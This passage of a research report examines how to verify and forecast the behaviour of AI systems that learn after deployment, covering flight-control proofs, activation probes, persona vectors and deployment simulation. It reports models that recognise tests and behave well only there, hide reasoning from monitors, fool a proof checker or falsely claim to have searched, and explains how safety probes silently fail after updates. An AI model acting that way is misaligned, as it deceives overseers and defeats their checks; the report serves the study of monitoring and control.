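A companion paper, *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024), explains how the team checked the controller beforehand. They considered the theory of stability margins for adaptive control too limited, so they used a genetic algorithm to search for the simulated aircraft that the controller handled worst, then retuned the controller for that aircraft. The search can use a realistic nonlinear model, which the short proof cannot, but it covers only the variations the team allowed. These included changes of up to 10% in the effect of the control surfaces,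 far less than the 80% loss in the X-15 simulation. The team did not check four of its 15 requirements, including those for behaviour in turbulence and after an engine failure. The paper notes that the FAA had still not certified any adaptive flight controller for use in national airspace.

### What a language model would need

A proof like this could cover a language model that learns from its users only if the signal that drives the learning also measured what the safety claim is about. For the aircraft, $e$ drives the learning and measures what the safety claim is about. Cursor's Tab model learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, so a bound on rejected suggestions would not limit insecure code.

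A proof would also require an equation for how users respond to the model. The aircraft's $a$ is unknown, but it is a single fixed number in an equation whose form is known. No comparable equation exists for millions of users, some of whom, like the group that attacked Tay, choose inputs to make the system fail.

The learned weights would have to affect the output in a simple way. The F-15's network adds up fixed features, each multiplied by one weight, which lets the awkward terms in the proof cancel. A language model's weights multiply one another through many layers. In the previous section's lopsided model, which has only two weights, the error would shrink steadily, like the aircraft's, if the weights changed continuously. Because they changed in one step of 0.05, an error of 1 became an error of −4.

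Finally, the bound would have to be tight enough to rule out the harm. A small error in roll rate is usually harmless, but a model that gives working bomb instructions even once has failed, even if its average error is tiny.

A product could come closer to these conditions by freezing the language model and learning only one number, such as the score at which a filter blocks a reply. It would learn that number from reliable labels of which replies were harmful. A proof might then cover how the number changes, while the tests of the language model would remain valid for that part of the product.

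## Does seeing inside a learning system help to predict its behaviour?

Anyone can read the learned state of a filter that learns a single number. Most learning systems have a far larger learned state, and their outputs show only part of it. In control theory, a system is observable if an engineer who knows its equations and inputs can work out its internal state from a finite record of its outputs.

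### A state that the outputs don't show

Engineers usually describe a system with two equations, which Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, give in the form

$$x' = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx + Du.$$

Here $x$ holds the internal states, $u$ the control inputs and $y$ the measurements. The matrix $A$ sets how the states influence one another, and $C$ determines which states the sensors measure.

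Two states are enough to show the difference between an observable system and one that isn't. Call them $a$ and $b$, let them change in steps with no control input, and measure only $a$:

$$a_{t+1} = 0.5\,a_t + c\,b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = 1.2\,b_t, \qquad y_t = a_t.$$

If $c$ is 0, $b$ never affects $a$. Starting from $a = 8$, the outputs are 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, whether $b$ started at 0 or at 1,000. Since $b$ grows by 20% at every step, it can become enormous without changing the outputs.

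If $c$ is 1, two successive outputs determine both states. The first output is $a$ itself, and rearranging the equation gives

$$b_t = y_{t+1} - 0.5\,y_t.$$

Outputs of 8 and then 5 mean that $b$ was 1 at the time of the first measurement.

A hidden state matters when a later update connects it to behaviour. Suppose $b$ starts at 1 and the system runs for 20 steps with $c = 0$. By then the output has shrunk almost to zero and $b$ has grown to about 38. If an update then sets $c$ to 1, the next output is about 38. Nobody could predict this from the earlier outputs, but an engineer who could read $b$ and knew about the update could calculate it exactly. The hair-trigger language models described earlier, which passed every test until they learned something harmless, are a more complicated case of the same problem.

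Even in the observable version, recovering the state requires knowing the equations. If $c$ is unknown, the outputs determine only the product $cb$, so a state of 1 with $c = 1$ produces the same outputs as a state of 100 with $c = 0.01$. In a learning system, the coefficients themselves may change.

The developer of a neural network can copy every weight and record every activation (the numbers the network calculates on the way from input to output), rather than having to infer the network's state from its outputs. It is harder to find out which of these billions of numbers matter for a safety claim, and how to use them to predict behaviour after the next update.

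### Logs and readable memories

Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests several measures, including a mandatory log of what a model learns from deployment. If the log held the starting weights, the update rule and all the data in order, a developer could in principle replay the learning and recover any earlier state. Jacklin and colleagues relay a similar point about flight software, that an adaptive program behaves deterministically when it starts from the same conditions and receives the same inputs.

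An exact replay may also require the same hardware. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran one language model with identical weights on two types of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of the 17 layers they compared. The differences hardly affected the safety classifier they were studying, but thousands of learning steps might amplify them.

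Replaying a log helps to explain past decisions. Barez points out that when a continually learning model causes harm, investigators may not know whether to blame the original training, the later learning or both. With a log, they could leave out a suspicious batch of data, repeat the learning and see whether the harmful behaviour disappears. The customer-service agent that suddenly became unsafe at round 60 left a log of this kind, and the change was traced to a highly rated refund. Someone could have forecast the change only by realising at the time that one generous refund would affect how the agent treated later customers.

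Notes in plain language are easier to check than weights. A person who read the memory of the DeepMind agent that fooled a proof checker could have found its description of the trick. But reading is less useful when each note looks harmless, like the household agents' lesson about lighting a stove. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject that note, and could have discovered the danger only by testing the model with the note in its memory.

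### A running estimate of error on the F-15

NASA researchers built a tool that estimates how much to trust a network while it learns. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tested it in a simulator of the modified F-15 from the previous section.

The tool treats the network's weights as uncertain. From the data so far, it calculates a probability distribution over the weights, and from that a range of plausible corrections, called a confidence interval. The calculation is simple for a network that adds up features $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a weight. If the errors in the weights are independent and have standard deviations $s_i$, the correction has a standard deviation of

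$$\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2 s_i^2}.$$

With two features, both equal to 1, and weights uncertain by 0.3 and 0.4, the correction is uncertain by 0.5.

The simulated aircraft was flying at 20,000 feet and three quarters of the speed of sound when one of its canards, the small control surfaces in front of the wings, failed. The pilot moved the stick back and forth, which made the network adapt. The confidence interval was narrow before the failure, became much wider when it happened, and narrowed again as the network adapted.

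This is information about the present, since the interval widened only after the canard had failed and so gave no advance warning. It could still help forecast the next few seconds, because a supervisor could rely less on the network while the interval was wide. Jacklin and colleagues suggest using the tool's output to stop and start the learning, and think a modified version of the tool could guarantee a maximum network error for certification.

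They also note that the tool cannot tell a local solution from a global one. A network learns by moving towards lower error, and it may settle where any small change increases the error, even though a very different set of weights would give a much lower one. Its outputs can then be steady and the interval narrow even though the answer is poor. Faulty measurements could also mislead the tool. In the previous section's example of a biased sensor, the measured error kept shrinking while the gain moved towards instability, and an estimate based on the same readings would probably have appeared to improve.

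Even a confident network may not improve the flight. In other simulations, Gupta and colleagues varied the strength and direction of the canards' effect. The network noticeably reduced the aircraft's overshoot when the canards' effect was reversed, but made essentially no difference when the effect was much stronger than normal.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test, a monitor can stop it before it does. The chain of thought therefore helps to predict behaviour, but only one or two actions ahead.

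The forecast fails if the model does the relevant thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

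Those comparisons are between separate releases, but learning in use could have the same effect. If feedback penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts without changing its behaviour. A finding that the written reasoning was informative on release day is therefore also evidence about $z_0$, and the developer would have to check again whether the reasoning is informative.

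### Directions for character traits

Researchers can also look for traits in the activations. An activation is a long list of numbers, so it can serve as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some traits correspond roughly to directions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find such a direction, called a persona vector. From a plain description of a trait such as sycophancy, an automatic procedure produces one group of replies that show the trait and another that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

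$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}.$$

Developers can monitor the trait by measuring how far new activations lie along $v$. They can also strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's activations, or suppress it by subtracting one.

The 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors also used them to predict how training data would change a model's character. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose sycophantic replies average (5, 2) and candid ones average (1, 2). The vector is the difference, (4, 0), so only the first coordinate matters. The model's own answers to a set of questions average (1.5, 2), and the answers in a proposed training set average (4, 7). The training answers are 2.5 units further in the sycophantic direction, so training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic.

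This forecast is available before any weights change, but it requires the training data, which a developer has only for the next update. It also covers only traits that someone thought to define. Measuring sycophancy, for example, would not have revealed Cursor's deliberately broken tool commands.

Persona vectors seem to keep working as a model is trained further. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, during its initial training. Even vectors from early checkpoints steered the same traits in the finished chat model. The directions kept changing for much of the initial training before they stabilised, and later training mostly altered how strongly the model expressed each trait. However, a slightly inaccurate vector can still steer a model, so the steering result doesn't show that measurements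 along an old vector stay accurate.

A direction can also improve a forecast based on tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour was unexpectedly 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the problem, so 8% may be too low, but it is a better guide than 0% to how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Chan and Barez had earlier feared that repeated evaluation would teach a learning system to recognise tests and behave well to pass them.

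### Checking whether refusal survives an update

A developer may be able to see what an update did by comparing recordings of the model's internal activity from before and after it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's internal representations before and after the narrow fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment. They found several features associated with misaligned characters, including one they called a toxic persona, whose activity could help to predict whether a model would misbehave.

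Barez wants to use such comparisons as a routine safety check. After each update, the developer would ask whether the mechanisms that implement refusal are still there. Barez calls this method differential interpretability and likens it to checking that the brakes are still connected to the wheels while the engine modifies itself.

Barez expects looking inside a model to be more efficient than testing it. If 50 known features implement refusal, a developer can check those 50 instead of searching an endless range of prompts. Developers could also run the check on every batch of updates, whereas full evaluations are too expensive to run that often. Finally, a mechanism might weaken considerably before the model starts to fail tests, so the check could warn developers early. Only this early warning would predict behaviour, and Barez offers it as a possibility without experimental evidence.

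The main difficulty, which Barez acknowledges, is that current interpretability methods assume the model stays fixed. Researchers fit a feature detector to the activations of one version of a model. If a detector for refusal gives a lower reading after an update, the refusal mechanism may have disappeared, or the model may now represent the same thing differently.

The two-weight models from an earlier section show how this can happen. For an input of 1, the value between the two weights is 1 in the balanced model and 10 in the lopsided one. A detector that raises an alarm when this value exceeds 5 would flag only the lopsided model, though the two models' outputs are identical.

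A steady reading can also be misleading. The detector may still respond to harmful requests after later layers have stopped using the information it detects. The model would then represent a request as harmful internally but comply anyway.

### Probes after fine-tuning

Researchers have tested this difficulty most thoroughly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, for example to flag harmful prompts. Probes take little enough computation to run on every request, and Shire and Kim cite research that informed the use of probes in Google's Gemini.

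Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then tested them again, without retraining, after 12 kinds of model update. Four sets of probes were trained to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that were unsafe rather than merely unsafe-sounding. Combining these with different layers and training samples gave 2,520 tests.

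Duan measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, caused a big drop in only 1–3% of tests. Fine-tuning caused a big drop in 43–54% of tests, and in about one test in seven it left the AUC below 0.7, which Duan treats as unusable.

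The kind of probe also made a large difference. Across all the updates, big drops occurred in 57% of tests of probes for private information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests. The 8% figure looks encouraging for Barez's proposal, especially as some of the updates retrained the models' refusals, but that probe classifies the prompt and doesn't check what the model does next. Shire and Kim describe a study of compressed models in which a harm probe's continued accuracy didn't guarantee that the model still refused.

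The information that the probes were trained to detect was usually still in the activations after fine-tuning. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the old probes had become less accurate mostly because their directions no longer matched the updated activations.

Shire and Kim studied a failure that the AUC misses. A working probe needs a threshold, and they set theirs to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then kept the probe and threshold fixed while they replaced the model with a publicly released successor:

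| Update | AUC | Harmful prompts flagged | False alarms multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, raw model to chat model | 0.917 → 0.911 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 17.4 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 7B, raw model to supervised fine-tuning | 0.973 → 0.976 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 5.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, next stage (training on preferences) | 0.986 → 0.986 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 1.05 |
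| OLMo 2 7B, final stage | 0.986 → 0.986 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 1.06 |

In the first row, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. (The table's factor is slightly larger because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) The failure in the second row is more dangerous, because the probe missed most harmful prompts after the update, and operators would have noticed only a drop in alarms.

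The AUC hardly changes because it measures only how often harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1, harmful prompts included, the same threshold flags about 9% of harmless prompts. If the update instead lowers every score by 1, the threshold flags only about 0.04%. Neither shift changes how the prompts rank, so the AUC stays the same.

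Duan found large changes in the AUC after fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim found almost none. The two studies used different updates and different probes. Duan tested six layers of each model with probes trained on at most a few hundred examples. Shire and Kim used 3,200 examples and reported their main results for the layer that had worked best before the update. A developer with well-made probes may therefore lose less accuracy than Duan did, but still has to check the threshold.

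The small changes in the last two rows are reassuring for systems that learn in small steps, but Shire and Kim compared only one version with the next. If every update multiplied false alarms by 1.05, they would double after about 15 updates, which a system on Cursor's five-hour cycle would reach in just over three days. Nobody knows whether the changes would add up or cancel out. Shire and Kim also found that fine-tuning on safety data changed the false-alarm rate more than the same amount of fine-tuning on general data, so an update meant to make a model safer can disrupt its safety monitor.

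### Repairing the measuring tool

Duan repaired probes by running the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitting a matrix that converts the new activations into the old format, so that the original probe can be used on them. This worked in all 111 cases that needed a repair, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.7.

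Shire and Kim found that such a conversion often leaves the threshold wrong. With one way of fitting the matrix, the false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another in 13 of 27. Choosing a new threshold worked better. When they ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold to flag 1% of them again, the average false-alarm rate was between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This method controls only false alarms, so a developer still needs prompts already known to be harmful to measure how many the probe now catches.

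Developers can also forecast which probes will fail. Duan trained a model to predict the change in AUC from facts known before the updated model is tested, such as the type of update, the layer and the geometry of the original activations. For types of update that the predictor had never seen, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. A developer with time to recheck only 30% of the probes could use it to catch up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than with simpler ways of choosing. But the predictor was barely better than an average for a model it hadn't seen. Duan recommends using it to decide what to check first, not to replace checking.

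### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for one thing that its designer chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding things nobody thought to look for. It starts with two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

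This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but in tests on three Claude models they became more informative as training went on. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the team used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and supported these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark where automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those using other methods.

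The tool learns from a particular model's activations, so updating that model could make the tool's descriptions less accurate, much as it does with a probe. The errors might be harder to notice, because a wrong description can still read well.

According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, but now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of what they are thinking. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

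The team wants to use interpretability to investigate misbehaviour after it happens and to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. An investigator can check their reading of an activation against the logs and what the model did. A developer deciding whether to release an update doesn't have that record yet, and predicting many updates ahead also requires some idea of what the system will encounter. For now, a developer could delay an update and test it more thoroughly if an internal reading looks suspicious, but a normal reading isn't enough to justify skipping the tests.

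## Can the course of learning be forecast and steered?

A learning system's past actions partly determine what it encounters next. A customer-service agent that grants generous refunds will attract more people who want refunds, and their ratings will affect how it treats the next customer. A forecast several updates ahead therefore has to account for this feedback loop as well as the system itself.

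### A control model of learning

The notation used so far has a learned state $z_t$ and an update rule $U$. The loop needs a second equation, in which the surroundings $E$ turn the last output and some outside events $w_t$ into the next input:

$$z_{t+1} = U(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = E(y_t, w_t).$$

To steer the system, a developer also needs to forecast its behaviour some updates ahead. If the forecast is bad, the developer can pause the learning, remove data from the next update or roll back to an earlier state. When $E$ consists of people, however, the developer lacks the equation for it that a flight engineer would have.

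Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, apply this kind of model to a single conversation. At each turn they measured how far a chat model's word probabilities diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which was given the user's original goal. They describe the divergence $D_t$ by

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $g$ is the systematic tendency to drift or return, $\eta_t$ is noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction, such as reminding the model of the goal.

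Suppose, with invented numbers, that each turn removes 20% of the divergence and adds 4 units. The divergence then settles at 20, where each turn removes as much as it adds. Reminders that subtract an average of 0.5 units per turn lower that level to 17.5. The estimates for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, at 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them.

Drift that settles is much easier to forecast than drift that keeps growing. But the conversations were short, with only eight turns in one of the two experiments. The evidence for a restoring force is weaker than it looks, because in any noisy series an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. Divergence from GPT-4.1 also doesn't measure safety.

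### Simulating many histories of use

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to forecast learning over many sessions. They accept that developers can't test every user's copy after every update. Instead, evaluators would run copies of the system through long series of simulated sessions in a closed test environment.

Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, simulated users can supply them in response to what the system does, or the system can choose its own next task. Only the last two options include the feedback loop. The ratings and corrections can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections.

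At regular intervals, the sandbox pauses learning to test the copy. Otherwise the copy could learn from the tests, which was one of Chan's and Barez's worries. The tests measure the system's capabilities and tendencies, such as how well it plans and how often it refuses. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this a behavioural profile. It is much smaller than the full learned state, and evaluators can compare it across systems.

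One use of these results is to map where learning can lead. If 200 independent histories, each simulating a year of use, all end with a safe profile, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such histories end badly. This goes further than the trial updates described earlier, which covered only the first update. With a million users, however, 1.5% would be 15,000 unsafe copies. The estimate also depends on the simulated users behaving like real ones.

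The other use is to train a predictive monitor. Each history supplies many examples of a state, the inputs that followed and the profile measured later, so ordinary supervised learning can train a model to predict the profile from the state and inputs. After release, the monitor might forecast whether a particular copy's refusal rate will fall below 95% within 20 sessions. It should also report its uncertainty, and warn when a copy becomes harder to predict or receives inputs that look like an attack. Longer forecasts are harder because the monitor also has to predict later inputs, which depend partly on the system's own outputs.

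This approach takes a lot of testing. Examining 200 histories at 50 points each, with 1,000 prompts at each point, requires 10 million replies. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue for the approach but don't try it, so the evidence comes from researchers who have forecast parts of the process.

### Forecasting a switch within a conversation

Pacchiardi and colleagues' example of a predictive monitor concerns in-context learning. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no questions answered as a particular character, such as a psychopath. They then measured the probability $p$ that the model would answer the next question as the same character.

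Their formula treats each example as evidence that the model should play this character. After $N$ examples,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + am.$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial inclination, $\gamma$ is the weight of the examples, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly additional examples lose their effect. The last term covers steering by a multiple $m$ of the character's direction, as with persona vectors.

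Take $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and no steering:

| Examples in the conversation | Probability of answering in character |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 36 | 88% |

A tester who stopped after four examples would see a mostly well-behaved model. Someone who knew the formula could predict that the switch would reach its halfway point at 16 examples, and could delay that point to 36 by steering against the character with $am=-2$.

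On data left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five characters. For the number of examples needed to reach the halfway point, the correlation was 0.97. This is the most accurate forecast of learning in a language model described here, but its scope is narrow. The left-out data covered new steering strengths but no new characters, and Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to average behaviour, not individual conversations. Every example pushed the model in the same direction, whereas a real conversation contains mixed evidence. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and steering had no clear effect on some others.

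### Forecasting the effect of training data

When a model learns through weight updates, a developer can read the data before the next update, though this may not help much. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets that look like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. The search produced 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours, such as recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 of the datasets, they predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%.

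The search favoured surprising datasets, so a developer's ordinary data should cause fewer such effects. But they do occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite the training of Claude Opus 4.7 on business-skills data, which turned out after deployment to have made the model more dishonest.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast such effects from a model's activations. They run the proposed training data through the untrained model, average the activations, and add a multiple of that average while the model answers test questions. If the answers change, training on the data may change them too. The team tested this on datasets that never mention a certain animal, place or politician but had been built to make the model favour it. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the share of answers naming the favourite was:

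| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome may not be able to tell which multiple is best. Forecasting does take less computing than training. The panda forecast took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 seconds to train the model and observe the result. With a saving of that size, many developers would probably still prefer a trial update.

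A short trial run may help predict the results of full training. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines a description of the data with measurements from a brief training run to predict how well a model will perform after the full run. Over more than 1,300 runs with one 7-billion-parameter model, this worked better than extrapolating from the early part of training. The method forecasts task performance and would need separate validation for safety.

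### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The most thorough comparison between forecasts and real use covers models that don't learn between releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced deployment simulation as an addition to the company's targeted tests and red-teaming. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in a technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

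The team takes real conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An automatic grader checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates it finds are the forecast. After release, the team measures the same rates in real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments in the GPT-5 series.

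OpenAI reports that the method correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). All 13 were kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. With so few cases, the result is also consistent with a true accuracy as low as 64%. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13 cases. When the team included other misbehaviour that changed by as much, such as deceiving users about tools, the method's accuracy was 84%.

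Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model's rates, although it came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might remove.

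The realistic conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified about 5% of both simulated and real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of cases from traditional evaluations. A learning system would therefore have less opportunity to behave differently when tested this way.

A company could run this simulation on each new checkpoint of a model that learns, but it would forecast only that checkpoint's behavior. The new model writes a single reply to each recorded conversation, so the simulation doesn't include how users would respond to it. This mattered little for one release, where the largest error from using the older model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulated environment had been perfect. Over hundreds of updates, the conversations could change much more.

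The *ContinualDrive* (2026) benchmark applies a series of weight updates to a deployed driving planner and compares each version with the original. Testers can score a planner against recorded drives or let it carry out its plans. The two methods can give different results for the same update because recorded drives do not react to what the planner does.

### Small differences that grow

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that could make sandbox results misleading even if the simulated users are realistic. One is sensitivity to small differences. Suppose a developer knows a number in the learned state to within 0.01. If every update multiplies this uncertainty by 0.9, then after 50 updates it is

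$$0.01 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 0.00005.$$

If every update multiplies it by 1.1, it becomes

$$0.01 \times 1.1^{50} \approx 1.2.$$

The second forecast is useless for a number that ranges from 0 to 1. More precise measurement helps surprisingly little. Reducing the starting uncertainty a hundredfold, to 0.0001, only doubles the time before it reaches 1, from about 48 updates to about 97. Long-range weather forecasts fail for the same reason, although meteorologists know the equations well. A system with this exponential sensitivity is called chaotic.

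Whether differences grow depends on the whole loop, not just the update rule. Suppose that each update moves the state a tenth of the way towards the latest input:

$$z_{t+1} = 0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,x_t.$$

If two copies receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at every update. Now suppose users react to each copy's behaviour in such a way that $x_t = 2z_t$. Then

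$$z_{t+1} = 0.9\,z_t + 0.2\,z_t = 1.1\,z_t,$$

and the difference grows. A sandbox with inputs written in advance would show stable learning in a system that is unstable with real users.

### More than one end state

The other obstacle is that learning may settle in several different places. Consider the rule

$$z_{t+1} = 1.5\,z_t - 0.5\,z_t^3,$$

and let $z=1$ stand for a cautious system and $z=-1$ for a reckless one. From 0.1, the state rises to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.33, and after eight updates it is almost exactly 1. Every start between 0 and 1 leads to the same end. From −0.1, the same rule leads to −1. If all the histories in a sandbox begin above zero, they will all end well and give no sign that a reckless end state exists.

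A single experiment can reveal either problem. If two nearly identical learning histories move far apart, that is evidence of sensitivity to small differences, and a history that settles somewhere new proves that there is another end state. To rule out these problems, evaluators would have to know what happens from every state the system can reach, including states that were never reached in a sandbox.

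The limit on bad histories calculated earlier still holds in such systems, because it concerns how often typical use ends badly. Neither obstacle affects that calculation if the simulated histories are a fair sample of real ones. But the limit does not apply to an attacker, who can look for the rare inputs that push the state below zero.

### How sensitive are real models?

The evidence so far is mixed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks identically except for one tiny change. In small image classifiers, changing a single weight at the very start produced clearly different networks. The same change had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Networks that had already been trained on another task, which are more like a deployed system that keeps learning, were orders of magnitude more stable. However, more of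 this earlier training made some language models less stable.

Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially, so a constant growth factor such as 1.1 would be a poor description of these systems. They compared weights, errors and internal representations but not refusal rates, so it is unclear how far two copies' refusal rates would diverge.

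Whether in-context learning is predictable can depend on the instruction, even when the model's weights stay the same. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, repeatedly fed a model's output back to it. When the instruction was to make a sentence more fluent while preserving its meaning, the text stayed close to a stable version. When the instruction was to summarise the text and negate its main idea, the meaning kept changing throughout the 50 steps. The second result is hardly surprising given the instruction, and the experiment used one small model and one starting sentence. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos in the internal activity of language models as they generate text, but generating text is a much shorter process than learning over months of use.

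### Designing systems that are easier to forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose learning methods that avoid these obstacles. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together when they receive the same experience:

$$|U(z,x,y,r) - U(z',x,y,r)| \le \lambda\,|z-z'|, \qquad \lambda < 1.$$

With such a rule, copies that go through the same experiences end up in the same state wherever they started, and small errors fade. But the feedback example shows that a contractive rule doesn't guarantee this if users react strongly to each copy's behaviour. The rule also makes the system forget. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, a lesson from 50 updates ago retains about 0.5% of its influence. Contraction doesn't make the end state safe either, since feedback that rewards bad behaviour would lead every copy to the same bad behaviour.

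A system's goals also affect how easily its learning can be forecast and steered. A system that seeks novelty will visit more states, which helps evaluators discover which states it can reach, but its path is harder to predict. One that avoids surprises is steadier but may settle into a state that is difficult to leave.

Another proposal is gated learning, which pauses a system's learning before it gains more experience than the forecast can cover. In the example with a factor of 1.1, a developer who can tolerate an uncertainty of 0.1 could let the system learn for 24 updates. The developer would then pause it and measure its state again, bringing the uncertainty back to 0.01 before learning resumes. A separate approach uses stricter gates, which limit what an update may change at all.

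Between these scheduled checks, a monitor would automatically pause the learning or roll it back when its forecasts became unreliable or the system approached states that the sandbox had never explored. *DriftGuard* (2026) is a step toward this for agents with memory. It compares counterfactual runs to estimate how the memory changes the agent's next action and the later consequences for security and the task. This could catch a harmful memory while the agent is working, but it does not forecast what the agent will go on to learn.

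Pausing too readily can also block useful updates. If a monitor always paused learning, for example, a hospital's software could not adjust to a new X-ray machine. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), which studies robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections, points out that a gate can have a perfect safety record by accepting no updates. It recommends counting the useful updates that get through as well as the harmful ones.

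### Objections to the proposal

Some critics may think that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true, but think experiments on today's systems could help settle the question. The forum post *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* leaves the question open. It focuses more on keeping memories in plain language and making updates easy to reverse, which would be useful even if forecasting failed.

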